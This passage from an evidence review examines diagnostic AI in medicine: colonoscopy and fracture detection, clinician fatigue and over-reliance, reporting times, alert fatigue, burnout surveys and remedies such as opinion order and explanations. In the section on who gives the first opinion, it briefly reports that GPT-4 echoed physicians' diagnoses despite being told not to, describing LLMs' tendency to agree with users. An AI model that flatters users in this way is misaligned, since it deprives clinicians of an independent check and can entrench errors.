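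Lu and colleagues favour fatigue as the explanation. Detection also fell, from 17.5% to 7.1%, among colonoscopies with a withdrawal of at least six minutes, which supports their view. But they note that doctors sometimes slow down at the end just to reach the standard time, so a withdrawal of six minutes can still include a hurried search.

The trials randomly assigned patients to software but not to a time of day, so the comparison of early with late sessions is observational. The patients also differed, with 64% of the early ones coming for screening compared with 56% of the late ones. All the doctors worked at one hospital, and the team that analysed the data had also developed the programs. The detection rate without software was low, at 5.7% in late sessions compared with about 46% in the Danish trial, which had older patients. Software may have less of a decline to prevent in hospitals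 where doctors already find most adenomas.

### Polyp marks later in the day

Other comparisons of the benefit of polyp marks at different times have had mixed results. In a conference abstract, *COMPUTER-AIDED COLONOSCOPY ALERT FATIGUE AND ITS EFFECT ON ADENOMA DETECTION*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) reported almost the opposite of Lu's result in 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. Detection without software was steady through the day. With the marks, it was about 10 points higher in a doctor's first three colonoscopies, but no higher in the fourth to seventh.

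Huang and colleagues suspect alert fatigue, but this is a guess because they don't report how many marks the doctors saw or dismissed. The software was also not randomly assigned, and the change in its benefit over the day falls just short of statistical significance, based on a rough calculation from the published intervals.

In the Danish trial, Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues found that the marks helped before and after noon. Detection did not decline in either group, so the software had no decline to prevent. Vilkoite, Tolmanis and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 400 patients in Riga to colonoscopy with or without marks. Detection was higher with the marks in the morning and the afternoon, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only two doctors took part, so their habits could have affected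 the result considerably.

| Adenoma detection rate | Without marks: earlier, later | With marks: earlier, later | Gain: earlier, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (Wuhan, marks only) | 13.7%, 5.7% | 25.3%, 14.7% | 11.6, 9.0 points |
| Huang and colleagues (Montreal) | 39.4%, 40.9% | 49.9%, 39.9% | 10.5, −1.0 points |
| Lagström and colleagues (Denmark) | 46.7%, 46.3% | 57.7%, 61.9% | 11.0, 15.6 points |
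| Vilkoite and colleagues (Riga) | 24.0%, 17.6% | 32.0%, 28.7% | 8.0, 11.1 points |

The rows use different definitions of "earlier" and "later", and the Wuhan rates without marks combine both trials, but the gains early in the day are very similar. Later in the day, the gain was somewhat larger in two studies, somewhat smaller in one and absent in another. Polyp marks therefore seem to help at most times of day, but there is no consistent sign that they help more when doctors have been working longer.

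### Night shifts

Colonoscopy lists normally end by evening, so none of these studies shows what happens to a doctor who has been awake all night. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (Albano, Vignati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing so. At an orthopaedic hospital in Milan, surgeons interpret X-rays themselves at night, and a radiologist checks the images the next morning. In February 2025 the hospital gave the surgeons a program that draws boxes around possible fractures. Albano and colleagues knew of no earlier research on whether such software helps orthopaedic surgeons under these conditions.

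In the five months before the change, the hospital recalled 31 of 13,813 patients (0.22%) because the radiologist disagreed with the surgeon. In the five months after it, the hospital recalled 27 of 14,842 (0.18%). The number of patients with missed fractures fell from 16 to 13, and the number whose treatment changed fell from 9 to 7. All these differences could easily be due to chance.

The study recorded too few errors to detect a moderate benefit. Even if the program halved the rate of missed fractures, researchers would need about 40,000 patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These surgeons were also injury specialists, so they needed less help than a junior doctor in a general hospital would.

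The radiologists could see the program's boxes when they checked the images in the morning. This may have helped them notice more of the surgeons' mistakes than before, which would hide some of the program's benefit. But a radiologist who relied on the boxes might overlook a fracture that both the surgeon and the program had missed, and then nobody would count the error. The study also has no daytime comparison, so it can't show whether the surgeons made more errors at night.

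There is better evidence that the software itself stays consistent. *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection* found that the program was equally accurate at all hours. Radiologists were least accurate in the early morning, when they had the most fractures to find, and their accuracy gradually declined in the afternoon. The argument that suggestions prevent tired clinicians' errors requires consistent software, but consistency is not enough, because a tired radiologist still has to decide whether to accept the software's suggestion.

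### Whether tired clinicians check less

Correct suggestions help tired clinicians more than rested ones because tired clinicians make more mistakes. Suppose a rested clinician is right in 80% of cases and a tired one in 75%, the software is right in 80%, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. Suppose also that both clinicians accept 65% of the suggestions that would correct them and 35% of those that would mislead them, roughly the rates in the CORA study. Accuracy then rises to about 85% for the rested clinician and 83% for the tired one, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.

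This assumes that tired clinicians judge suggestions as well as rested ones do, but they may not. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* explains that lost sleep slows thinking, weakens short-term memory and makes people persist with an idea when they should consider others. A tired radiologist may find it easier to accept a suggestion than to search the scan for evidence against it. In the example, if the tired clinician followed 55% of the misleading suggestions instead of 35%, the gap would return to 5 points.

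The tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. The ten-second countdown on half of the images did not make participants abandon correct assessments more often. When they did abandon one, their average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance because it rests on only 38 assessments.

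Participants also anchored more strongly on the program's estimate when they were short of time. When the program's estimate was 10 points higher, their final estimate was on average 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. A separate measure of reliance, on which 0 means ignoring the program and 1 means copying it, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

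Greater reliance did not make the participants worse overall. The countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with the program. The program may have reduced the effect of time pressure, although the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

However, time pressure differs from fatigue. A ten-second limit leaves a rested pathologist no time to check, but it doesn't reproduce the poor concentration that a tired pathologist may have even with plenty of time. Rosbach and colleagues add that a countdown doesn't closely imitate time pressure at work either, because that usually comes from a long list of cases.

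A laboratory experiment outside medicine suggests that sleepy people can become more careful. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system while a program diagnosed its faults. Each student worked one session during the day and one at night after more than 20 hours awake. The program gave its only wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session. Seven of the 16 students who saw it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night. At night the students also took longer to check the program's diagnoses and looked at more of the relevant readings.

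The students may have known they were impaired and made up for it with extra effort. But they had been warned that the program could be wrong, and they had few other demands on their attention. The extra checking also slowed their responses to a second task at night. An emergency doctor with a full waiting room may not be able to spend more time on each suggestion. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that tired people always defer more to software.

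### Randomising the time in the shift

A convincing trial would randomise both the software and the point in the shift at which clinicians see each case. Researchers could then measure how much accuracy falls over a shift without suggestions, and whether it falls less with them. Urgent cases can't wait, but a hospital could shuffle the order of routine scans. The English breast screening trial of over a million women shows this is feasible on a large scale. In half of the pairs, both readers read a batch of mammograms in the same order, and in the other half one reader started from the end.

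Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose errors rise from 2.5% to 3.7% between the first and second halves of a shift, as they did at night in the CT study, and suggestions remove the rise completely. Researchers would need about 24,000 scans to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, more than twice as many as in the CT study. They would need more if suggestions removed only part of the rise, or if errors clustered among a few radiologists.

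Researchers also need to know what tired clinicians do when the software is wrong, but they can't plant wrong suggestions in the care of real patients. They could instead repeat Hanna's experiment with old images, asking radiologists to read some with suggestions and some without, after a normal day and after a night shift. If the radiologists recorded a first answer before seeing each suggestion, researchers could calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately for day and night. A short reaction-time test before each session would show whether the least alert radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often.

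Hospitals can deal with fatigue without waiting for these results. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which the daily decline in detection disappeared when doctors worked three-hour sessions, had 45 minutes for each colonoscopy or saw no more than six patients in four hours. They object that many busy hospitals can't adopt such schedules, which is probably true. But it would be useful for a trial to compare the software with shorter sessions, which reduce hurry and fatigue without exposing anyone to a wrong suggestion.

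## Do suggestions lighten the workload or add to it?

Diagnostic software can reduce the number of readings, as in MASAI, where radiologists did 44% fewer, and it can shorten those that remain. But clinicians also have to check each suggestion and decide what to do if it seems wrong. The review *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes radiologists who explain in the report why they disagree with a false mark. Some hospitals keep the marks on file, and a radiologist may look more at fault for missing something that AI had detected.

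Whether suggestions lighten the workload depends partly on how often the software finds something. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, cite research on chest X-rays in which software shortened reading times for normal images and lengthened them for abnormal ones. Suppose a program saves 5 seconds on each scan it clears and adds 20 seconds to each scan it flags. It then saves time overall only if it flags fewer than one scan in five. That is easy to achieve in breast screening, where nearly all the women are healthy, and much harder in a hospital where many patients are ill.

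Some programs move urgent scans to the front of the queue, which shortens the wait for those scans but doesn't reduce the radiologist's workload, because the radiologist still reads every scan. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) includes a study by Arbabshirani and colleagues in which the median wait for scans flagged as showing bleeding in the brain fell from about eight and a half hours to 19 minutes. The shorter wait could matter enormously to the patient.

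### Reading and reporting times

Most studies of AI in everyday imaging report time savings, but pooled results show no significant change. Of the 33 studies in Wenderott's review that timed a task, 22 found that it took less time with AI, 13 of them significantly so. Twelve of the studies were similar enough to pool in three groups (reading CT scans, performing colonoscopies and reporting suspected brain bleeds), and none of the groups showed a significant change. The results varied so much that a useful saving remains possible, but more than half of the 48 studies in the review had actual or potential conflicts of interest. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, a later review, found gains in 22 of 31 studies, no change in seven and losses in two.

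Many of these studies were short, which is a problem if clinicians need time to get used to the software. In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed 74 radiologists at two Beijing hospitals for longer. Both hospitals had introduced software that finds and measures lung nodules (small growths in the lungs) and drafts text for the report. They analysed 185,044 CT reports and compared the change in drafting time for chest scans with the change for other scans, for which the software was not used.

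| Average minutes per report | Before the software | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Anzhen, chest | 9.22 | 8.46 | 6.63 |
| Beijing Anzhen, other scans | 7.36 | 7.30 | 7.39 |
| Tsinghua Changgung, chest | 6.09 | 7.18 | no data |
| Tsinghua Changgung, other scans | 7.70 | 7.90 | no data |

At Beijing Anzhen, the software was associated with reports taking 0.70 minutes less in the first year and 2.66 minutes less in the second (95% confidence interval 1.96 to 3.35). At Tsinghua Changgung, reports took 0.90 minutes longer with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

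The study's combined estimate for the two hospitals is an increase of 0.86 minutes (0.14 to 1.57). This figure is probably misleading, because the mix of hospitals changed. Tsinghua Changgung, where chest reports were quick, supplied 79% of the chest reports before the software was introduced and 25% afterwards. Even if each hospital had kept its original speed, that shift would have made the average chest report take about 1.7 minutes longer. The statistical model adjusted for one hospital being slower overall, but apparently not for it being slower on chest scans in particular. Liu, Wu and colleagues also advise caution about the combined figure, though they attribute the problem to the hospitals' different timelines.

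The researchers think radiologists need time to adapt, and that those at Beijing Anzhen adapted faster because they were more experienced. That is plausible, but Tsinghua Changgung adopted the software too late to provide a second year of data, so nobody knows whether its radiologists would have caught up. The second year at Beijing Anzhen also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mix of patients having chest scans may have changed more than the mix having other scans. The times cover only the junior radiologists' first drafts, so the real saving was smaller if senior radiologists spent longer correcting them.

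Newer software drafts the whole report. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues studied a program that did this for X-rays of any part of the body at a group of 12 US hospitals. Radiologists took an average of 159.8 seconds per X-ray with the drafts, 15.5% less than the 189.2 seconds they took before they had them. Colleagues who reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts found no difference in accuracy.

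The radiologists often changed a lot of the text. Their edits came to about 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest X-ray and about 63% for other X-rays, so even a draft that needs heavy editing may be quicker than starting from nothing. But the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to open a draft and may have done so more often for simple cases. Radiologists who did not use the program got no faster in the same period, so a general speeding-up of the department is an unlikely explanation.

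### Faster because they checked less?

A clinician can also save time by accepting a suggestion without checking it. A 2026 randomised trial by Knitza and colleagues raises this possibility. It tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM with European approval for medical use, on 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatology specialists. Each diagnosed three written cases of rare inflammatory diseases. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), physicians took 94 seconds per case with Prof. Valmed and 206 seconds with their usual resources. Their leading diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with it and 35.0% without it.

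With the program, the physicians took half as long and were no less accurate, but many of them may simply have adopted its answer. Prof. Valmed working alone was also right in 33.3% of cases, as one would expect if they had, and Knitza and colleagues reported substantial over-reliance in analyses they call exploratory. The physicians' average confidence rose from 39% before they consulted the program to 57% afterwards, well above their accuracy. Because the study used three difficult cases, it can't show how the program would perform in an ordinary clinic, where a physician who spends 94 seconds on a common complaint may do perfectly well.

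In the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, the saving was much smaller. Physicians spent a median of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, and the adjusted difference could have been anywhere from 195 seconds saved to 31 seconds lost. Physicians in this trial also had more to write for each case.

Clinicians can also save time with diagnostic software while making little use of its diagnoses. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of cases of severe narrowing of the aortic valve, in a sample chosen for the study. The software identified all of them. With its help the cardiologists reported faster, which a hospital measuring only reporting time would have counted as a success, but their diagnoses changed little, especially among the most experienced.

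### Alert fatigue

Alerts differ from draft reports in that clinicians don't ask for them and can't choose when to deal with them. This makes alert fatigue a particular risk.

The standard example is a sepsis model from Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals. This is the deployed model with an area under the curve of 0.63 that Sánchez cites. When outside researchers tested it in 2021, it had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it would flag 33, miss 67, and wrongly flag about 242 patients without sepsis, or about seven false alerts for each correct one.

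If a nurse or doctor needs three minutes to check each alert, finding one patient with sepsis takes about 25 minutes. Because 88% of the alerts are false, people who use the model learn to ignore them. Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts, but the model already misses two-thirds of patients with sepsis and would then miss more.

Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This should help where a hospital's patients differ from those in the original data. But the number of false alerts also depends on the alert threshold and on how common sepsis is on the ward, so each hospital still needs to test the model on its own patients to see whether that number is tolerable.

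Alerts can be far more selective. The X-ray program that Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues studied also looked for unexpected cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that needed urgent attention. It screened 97,651 X-rays in under three months and flagged 78, about one a day. Radiologists confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of the 78 (72%). Twenty-four of the alerts were for an unexpected pneumothorax that led the radiologist to contact the patient's team, and the program missed nine other such cases.

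The program's flags were ready in a median of 24 seconds, whereas radiologists took about 25 minutes to notify the team. In one case, an emergency department sent home a patient with a large pneumothorax and had to call the patient back six hours later. An alert might have prevented this, but nobody was shown the program's alerts during the study. The study therefore cannot show whether clinicians would have kept paying attention to them.

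Whether clinicians act on alerts depends on more than the ratio of false alerts to correct ones. The safety net in the PRAIM breast screening study had a worse ratio than Epic's sepsis model, yet radiologists accepted nearly half of its alerts. The safety net's alerts were rare, and each pointed to a particular spot on a scan the radiologist had just read. A sepsis alert can arrive while the clinician is busy with someone else, and checking it means reviewing the whole patient. Even when alerts are accurate, clinicians may not act on them, as their partial compliance with AI Consult's red warnings showed.

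### Burnout among radiologists

The largest survey found more burnout among radiologists who used AI most, the opposite of what one might expect if AI made their work easier. Liu, Ding and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists at 1,143 Chinese hospitals in 2023, and classed those who used AI regularly or consistently as AI users. After weighting to make the two groups more alike, 40.9% of users and 38.6% of the others had burnout. The odds of burnout were 17% higher for regular users and 39% higher for consistent users than for radiologists who used AI rarely or never. The gap came mainly from emotional exhaustion, with almost no difference in detachment from patients and work.

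Surveys taken at a single moment can't establish that AI caused the difference in burnout between radiologists who use it and those who don't. Suppose AI has no effect on burnout. Of 100 radiologists with heavy workloads, 50 are burned out and 60 use AI. Of 100 with light workloads, 30 are burned out and 40 use AI. If burnout is equally common among users and non-users within each group, 42 of the 100 AI users will be burned out (30 with heavy workloads and 12 with light ones), compared with 38 of the 100 non-users.

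The AI users in the Chinese survey had heavier workloads than the non-users. They worked a median of 45 hours a week and read 131 images a day, compared with 40 hours and 100 images. Weighting for workload and other differences reduced the gap in burnout from 5.6 percentage points to 2.3. Differences that the questionnaire measured poorly or not at all could explain the rest.

In an editorial covered by Radiology Business' *Frequent AI use may increase radiologists’ risk of burnout*, two Mayo Clinic researchers suggest that burnout may also lead to AI use, rather than result from it, if burned-out radiologists turn to AI for relief. Liu, Ding and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that the rise in burnout with more frequent use strengthens their findings. That pattern doesn't do much to answer the objection, because the most exhausted radiologists might also use AI the most.

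The link between AI use and burnout was strongest among radiologists with a low opinion of AI. In that group, consistent users had 2.5 times the odds of burnout (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 4.71), compared with 1.3 times among radiologists who viewed AI favourably. Having to use software they distrust may well drain people, but burnout may also make them think less of everything at work, including the software.

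The other Chinese survey suggests the opposite. Fang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Burnout crisis in Chinese radiology*, surveyed radiologists and technicians at 68 public hospitals between February and July 2024. Parikh and Lexa report that radiologists who had used AI for longer tended to have less burnout, and that Fang and colleagues recommend AI to prevent it.

The two surveys don't strictly contradict each other, because one measured how often radiologists used AI and the other how long they had been using it. New software might be tiring at first and helpful later, as the reporting times at Beijing Anzhen suggest. But radiologists who found AI exhausting may have stopped using it or left their jobs, so the long-term users may be those who never found it tiring. The second survey has the same weakness as the first, and its recommendation goes beyond its evidence.

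In a recent review, Parikh and Lexa conclude that the evidence is limited and conflicting. In a commentary covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *Can AI save radiologists from burnout?*, Nedim Beste and Thomas Dratsch, who led the experiment on wrong BI-RADS suggestions, write that these two surveys are the only published studies that directly test the link.

### More rest or more cases

Saving time on each case reduces a clinician's workload only if the number of cases stays about the same. Liu, Wu and colleagues calculate that the saving at Beijing Anzhen would give a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day about two extra hours, and suggest using the time for more patients, shorter waits and complex cases. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues express their saving as a cut in the radiologist shifts needed, from about 79 to 67. Either use could help patients or short-staffed hospitals, but neither gives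 the radiologists on duty more rest.

In their commentary *Between automation and alienation*, Can and Nawabi (2026) warn that managers may turn efficiency gains into higher productivity targets. They add that constantly checking a program's output can itself be a strain, and recommend protected breaks and limits on workload. Parikh and Lexa point out that normal scans give radiologists some relief between difficult ones and keep them familiar with normal anatomy. If software takes over the normal scans, a radiologist may read fewer scans but spend the whole day on the hardest. A count of readings, like MASAI's, would not measure this added difficulty.

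*Artificial Intelligence-based Automated Echocardiographic Analysis and the Workflow of Sonographers* (Sakamoto, Kagiyama and colleagues, 2025) reports a small randomised trial that measured time, number of cases and fatigue. It studied four sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans of the heart, at a Tokyo hospital. Each morning a computer randomly assigned the sonographer in one booth to work with or without AI that day. The software took measurements from the images, and the sonographer checked and corrected them. The software didn't suggest diagnoses, so the trial is only indirect evidence about software that does.

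| Average over 19 days of each kind | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per examination | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| Examinations per day | 16.7 | 14.1 |
| Measurements per examination | 85 | 25 |
| Mental fatigue score at the end of the day | 4.1 | 4.7 |

The sonographers used the saved time to do more examinations. Multiplying the averages suggests that they spent about 217 minutes a day examining patients with AI, compared with 202 without it. They still reported less mental fatigue with AI, perhaps because the software had taken over the most repetitive part of the job.

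This is encouraging because it suggests that clinicians could see more cases without getting more tired if the software removes the right tasks. But the sonographers knew which days were AI days, and people who like a tool may report less tiredness when they use it. The difference in fatigue was only just statistically significant (*P* = .039), and with four people at one hospital, individual preferences could have affected it considerably. The trial also ran for only two months, too short to show whether the benefit would last if the hospital came to expect 17 examinations every day.

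### Trials of workload

A larger trial could separate the software's effect on fatigue from the effect of how hospitals use the time it saves. Researchers could randomly assign radiology departments to work without the software, to use it with the same number of cases as before, or to use it with no limit on cases. If fatigue fell only in the departments with a fixed caseload, the software could reduce fatigue, but hospitals would be using the saved time for more cases. If fatigue fell in neither group that had the software, checking the suggestions would probably take as much effort as the software saved.

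To tell whether suggestions lighten the workload, researchers would need to record hours worked, cases read and the time senior colleagues spend on corrections, because saving one person time can mean extra work for another. A reaction-time test at the end of each shift would measure fatigue with less influence from wishful thinking than a questionnaire alone. Researchers should also count errors, since participants in the Prof. Valmed trial may have saved time by checking less.

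Burnout develops slowly, so the trial would have to run for many months. It would also need many participants. In the survey by Liu, Ding and colleagues, the average score for emotional exhaustion was about 21 out of 54, and scores varied widely. Detecting a 3-point difference between two groups would take roughly 700 radiologists, and detecting the 1.1-point difference found in the survey would take about 5,000. Randomising whole departments would require even more participants, because colleagues share the same managers and queue of scans.

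## Can over-reliance be reduced without losing the benefit?

Clinicians who distrust software follow fewer of its wrong suggestions, but they are likely to reject more of its correct ones too, which can easily do more harm than good. If the physicians in the CORA study had resisted wrong suggestions 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy would have risen by about 0.65 points. Accepting correct suggestions just 3 points less often would have cancelled this gain, because there were far more cases where CORA could correct them than mislead them. Judging a remedy for over-reliance therefore requires both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which the main studies of remedies have not measured together.

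### Who gives the first opinion

Sánchez recommends that doctors form their own view before looking at the software's suggestion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and reused the six written cases and scoring scheme from the GPT-4 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues.

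In one group, physicians pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4 and saw its five leading diagnoses and seven next steps before writing their own answers. Physicians in the other group first answered alone with the usual reference works, then gave GPT-4 the case and their answers. The program could then combine the two opinions in a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis and the evidence for and against it. Physicians could question the program before submitting a final answer.

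| | Average score | Gain over physicians alone (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 75% | |
| AI opinion second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI opinion first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The AI alone, whose score the abstract gives as 90% (apparently the median), did not do significantly better than the physicians who used it. The 3-point gap between seeing the AI's opinion first and thinking first could also be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), so thinking first brought no visible advantage and may have lowered scores.

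This is weak evidence against thinking first, because the AI was better than the physicians at these cases, so anything that made them rely on it more would tend to raise their scores. The researchers also didn't plant any errors in the AI's advice, so they couldn't test which order protects physicians better when the advice is wrong.

The second-opinion group provides some information about harm. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores out of 4 for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, with 102 points gained and 13 lost in total. But nobody in the trial got a second look without the AI, and Everett and colleagues don't report how often the AI was right in the cases where scores fell, so neither reliance rate can be calculated.

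Letting the physician go first also made the AI less independent. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened even though the researchers had instructed the program to disregard the physician's answers. LLMs tend to agree with their users, and a second opinion that repeats the first is of little use. Developers could avoid the problem by having the program produce its list before it receives the physician's.

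Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the earlier trial, in which access to GPT-4 hardly helped, noting that the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. A facilitator also showed everyone how to paste in the whole case, so a poor question was less likely to hurt their results. These differences may explain as much of the gain as the table of combined opinions does.

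### Explanations

If clinicians could see why a program suggests a diagnosis, they might be able to reject the bad suggestions and keep the good ones. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this on 101 US radiologists. All of them diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each consisting of a few lines of text and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

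| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no help, in points | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's first diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's first diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

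*The ranges are for cases with sound and with faulty explanations.*

When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its list gave that diagnosis more than twice as often as the others. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages readers from thinking of anything else. Some of the radiologists would probably have made the same mistakes without the list, but the researchers didn't record their initial answers, so the number is unknown. For example, one patient had a melanoma that had spread from her eye, and the list put "metastatic carcinoma" first, an error a radiologist could easily make alone.

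Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain. Spitzer and colleagues think it helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures give limited support for this. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30%) as with a bare diagnosis (25% to 31%). They were 7.2 points more accurate with the reasoning, but the advice was also right 5 points more often, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its answers.

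The researchers tried to remove this advantage by looking only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without help, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, and the reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was right. With only 20 cases, the effect of the format is hard to separate from chance differences in which cases GPT-4 got right.

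An earlier experiment with a different kind of explanation was more discouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some cases included predictions from an AI model that was deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. These biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

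The two experiments' results may differ partly because the explanations were of different types. A heatmap shows which part of a scan a program used but not how it interpreted that part, and a bright patch over the lower lung could fit pneumonia or heart failure equally well. A radiologist can check the claims in written reasoning against the scan. The results are also closer than they first seem, because the experiments measured different things. The 12.2-point gain is an average over mostly correct advice, whereas Jabbour and colleagues reported the effect of biased advice separately. When the advice was wrong, step-by-step reasoning offered no clear protection compared with a bare diagnosis.

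Explanations can also be misleading. Sánchez notes that heatmaps and similar methods only approximate what a program did, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. An LLM's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. Physicians in the CORA study had source passages to read, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers that a passage seemed to support.

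### Training

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried a training exercise with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. The weakest students gained the most, though they had the most room to improve.

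The students then rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those whose accuracy had improved and those whose accuracy had worsened both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy hadn't changed. They noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently couldn't tell whether the change was for the better. Asking clinicians whether a program misleads them is therefore unlikely to identify the people who need help.

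All the students attended the lecture, so the exercise can't show whether the lecture made them more careful. The Pakistani trial of physicians with 20 hours of training had the same limitation. A better test would randomly assign students to the lecture or to repeated practice on cases with both right and wrong suggestions, with feedback after each case on whether they should have trusted the software. Comparing students' answers before and after each suggestion would give both reliance rates.

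Training can change how often clinicians act on advice. Clinicians at Penda left far fewer of AI Consult's red warnings unresolved after coaching. But the coaching encouraged them to respond to warnings. It would have improved their judgement only if it also helped them recognise incorrect ones.

### Tracking overrides, reversals and unaided performance

A hospital could also watch for over-reliance after introducing a program. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of suggestions that clinicians reject, but it is hard to interpret. Sánchez points out that almost no overrides could mean that clinicians accept everything uncritically, or that the program is accurate, the cases are easy or the software makes it difficult to disagree. Many overrides could mean that clinicians are vigilant or that they have alert fatigue.

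Tracking reversals is more informative. In a reversal, a clinician records a provisional diagnosis and changes it after seeing the suggestion. Reviewers then need to find out which diagnosis was right. In this invented example, two hospitals each have 200 cases in which the clinician and the software disagree. At each hospital, the software is right in 150 cases and the clinician in 50.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
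|---|---|---|
| Clinician overrides the software | 80 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| Overrides that were correct | 30 | 45 |
| Relative AI reliance | 100 of 150 (67%) | 115 of 150 (77%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Correct final diagnoses | 130 | 160 |

The override rates are identical, but clinicians at Hospital B make 30 more correct diagnoses. A hospital that tracked only overrides would miss this difference. A random sample of overrides and reversals would be enough to estimate both rates, so the hospital wouldn't need to investigate all 200 cases. Reviewers should also check some cases in which the clinician and the software agreed, to find errors that both made.

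NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, advises hospitals to record which version of a program was in use and the reasons clinicians gave for following or overriding it. The advice is partly meant to help hospitals defend themselves against lawsuits, but the records would also help reviewers notice when an update had made a program worse.

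To find out whether clinicians are losing skill, a hospital would have to measure how well they do without the software. Sánchez proposes regular audits of this kind but says that nobody knows how often to hold them or how large a change they could detect. In the Polish colonoscopy study, adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. An audit would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the software arrived and another 820 from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large. A large department could manage that, but an audit could hardly assess an individual doctor. The patients in the audit would also go without software that probably helps to find adenomas.

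### How liability encourages deference

The law can push clinicians towards over-reliance even when they judge suggestions well. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research with mock jurors by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues. In the main study, published in NEJM AI in May 2025, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan, and decided whether to side with the patient who sued.

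When the AI had flagged the brain bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient. When the AI had missed it too, 50.0% did, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a post by AZmed, which sells radiology software. When the case didn't mention AI, just over 56% did, Medicine@Brown (2025) reports. For the lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient if the AI had flagged it and 63.5% if it had not.

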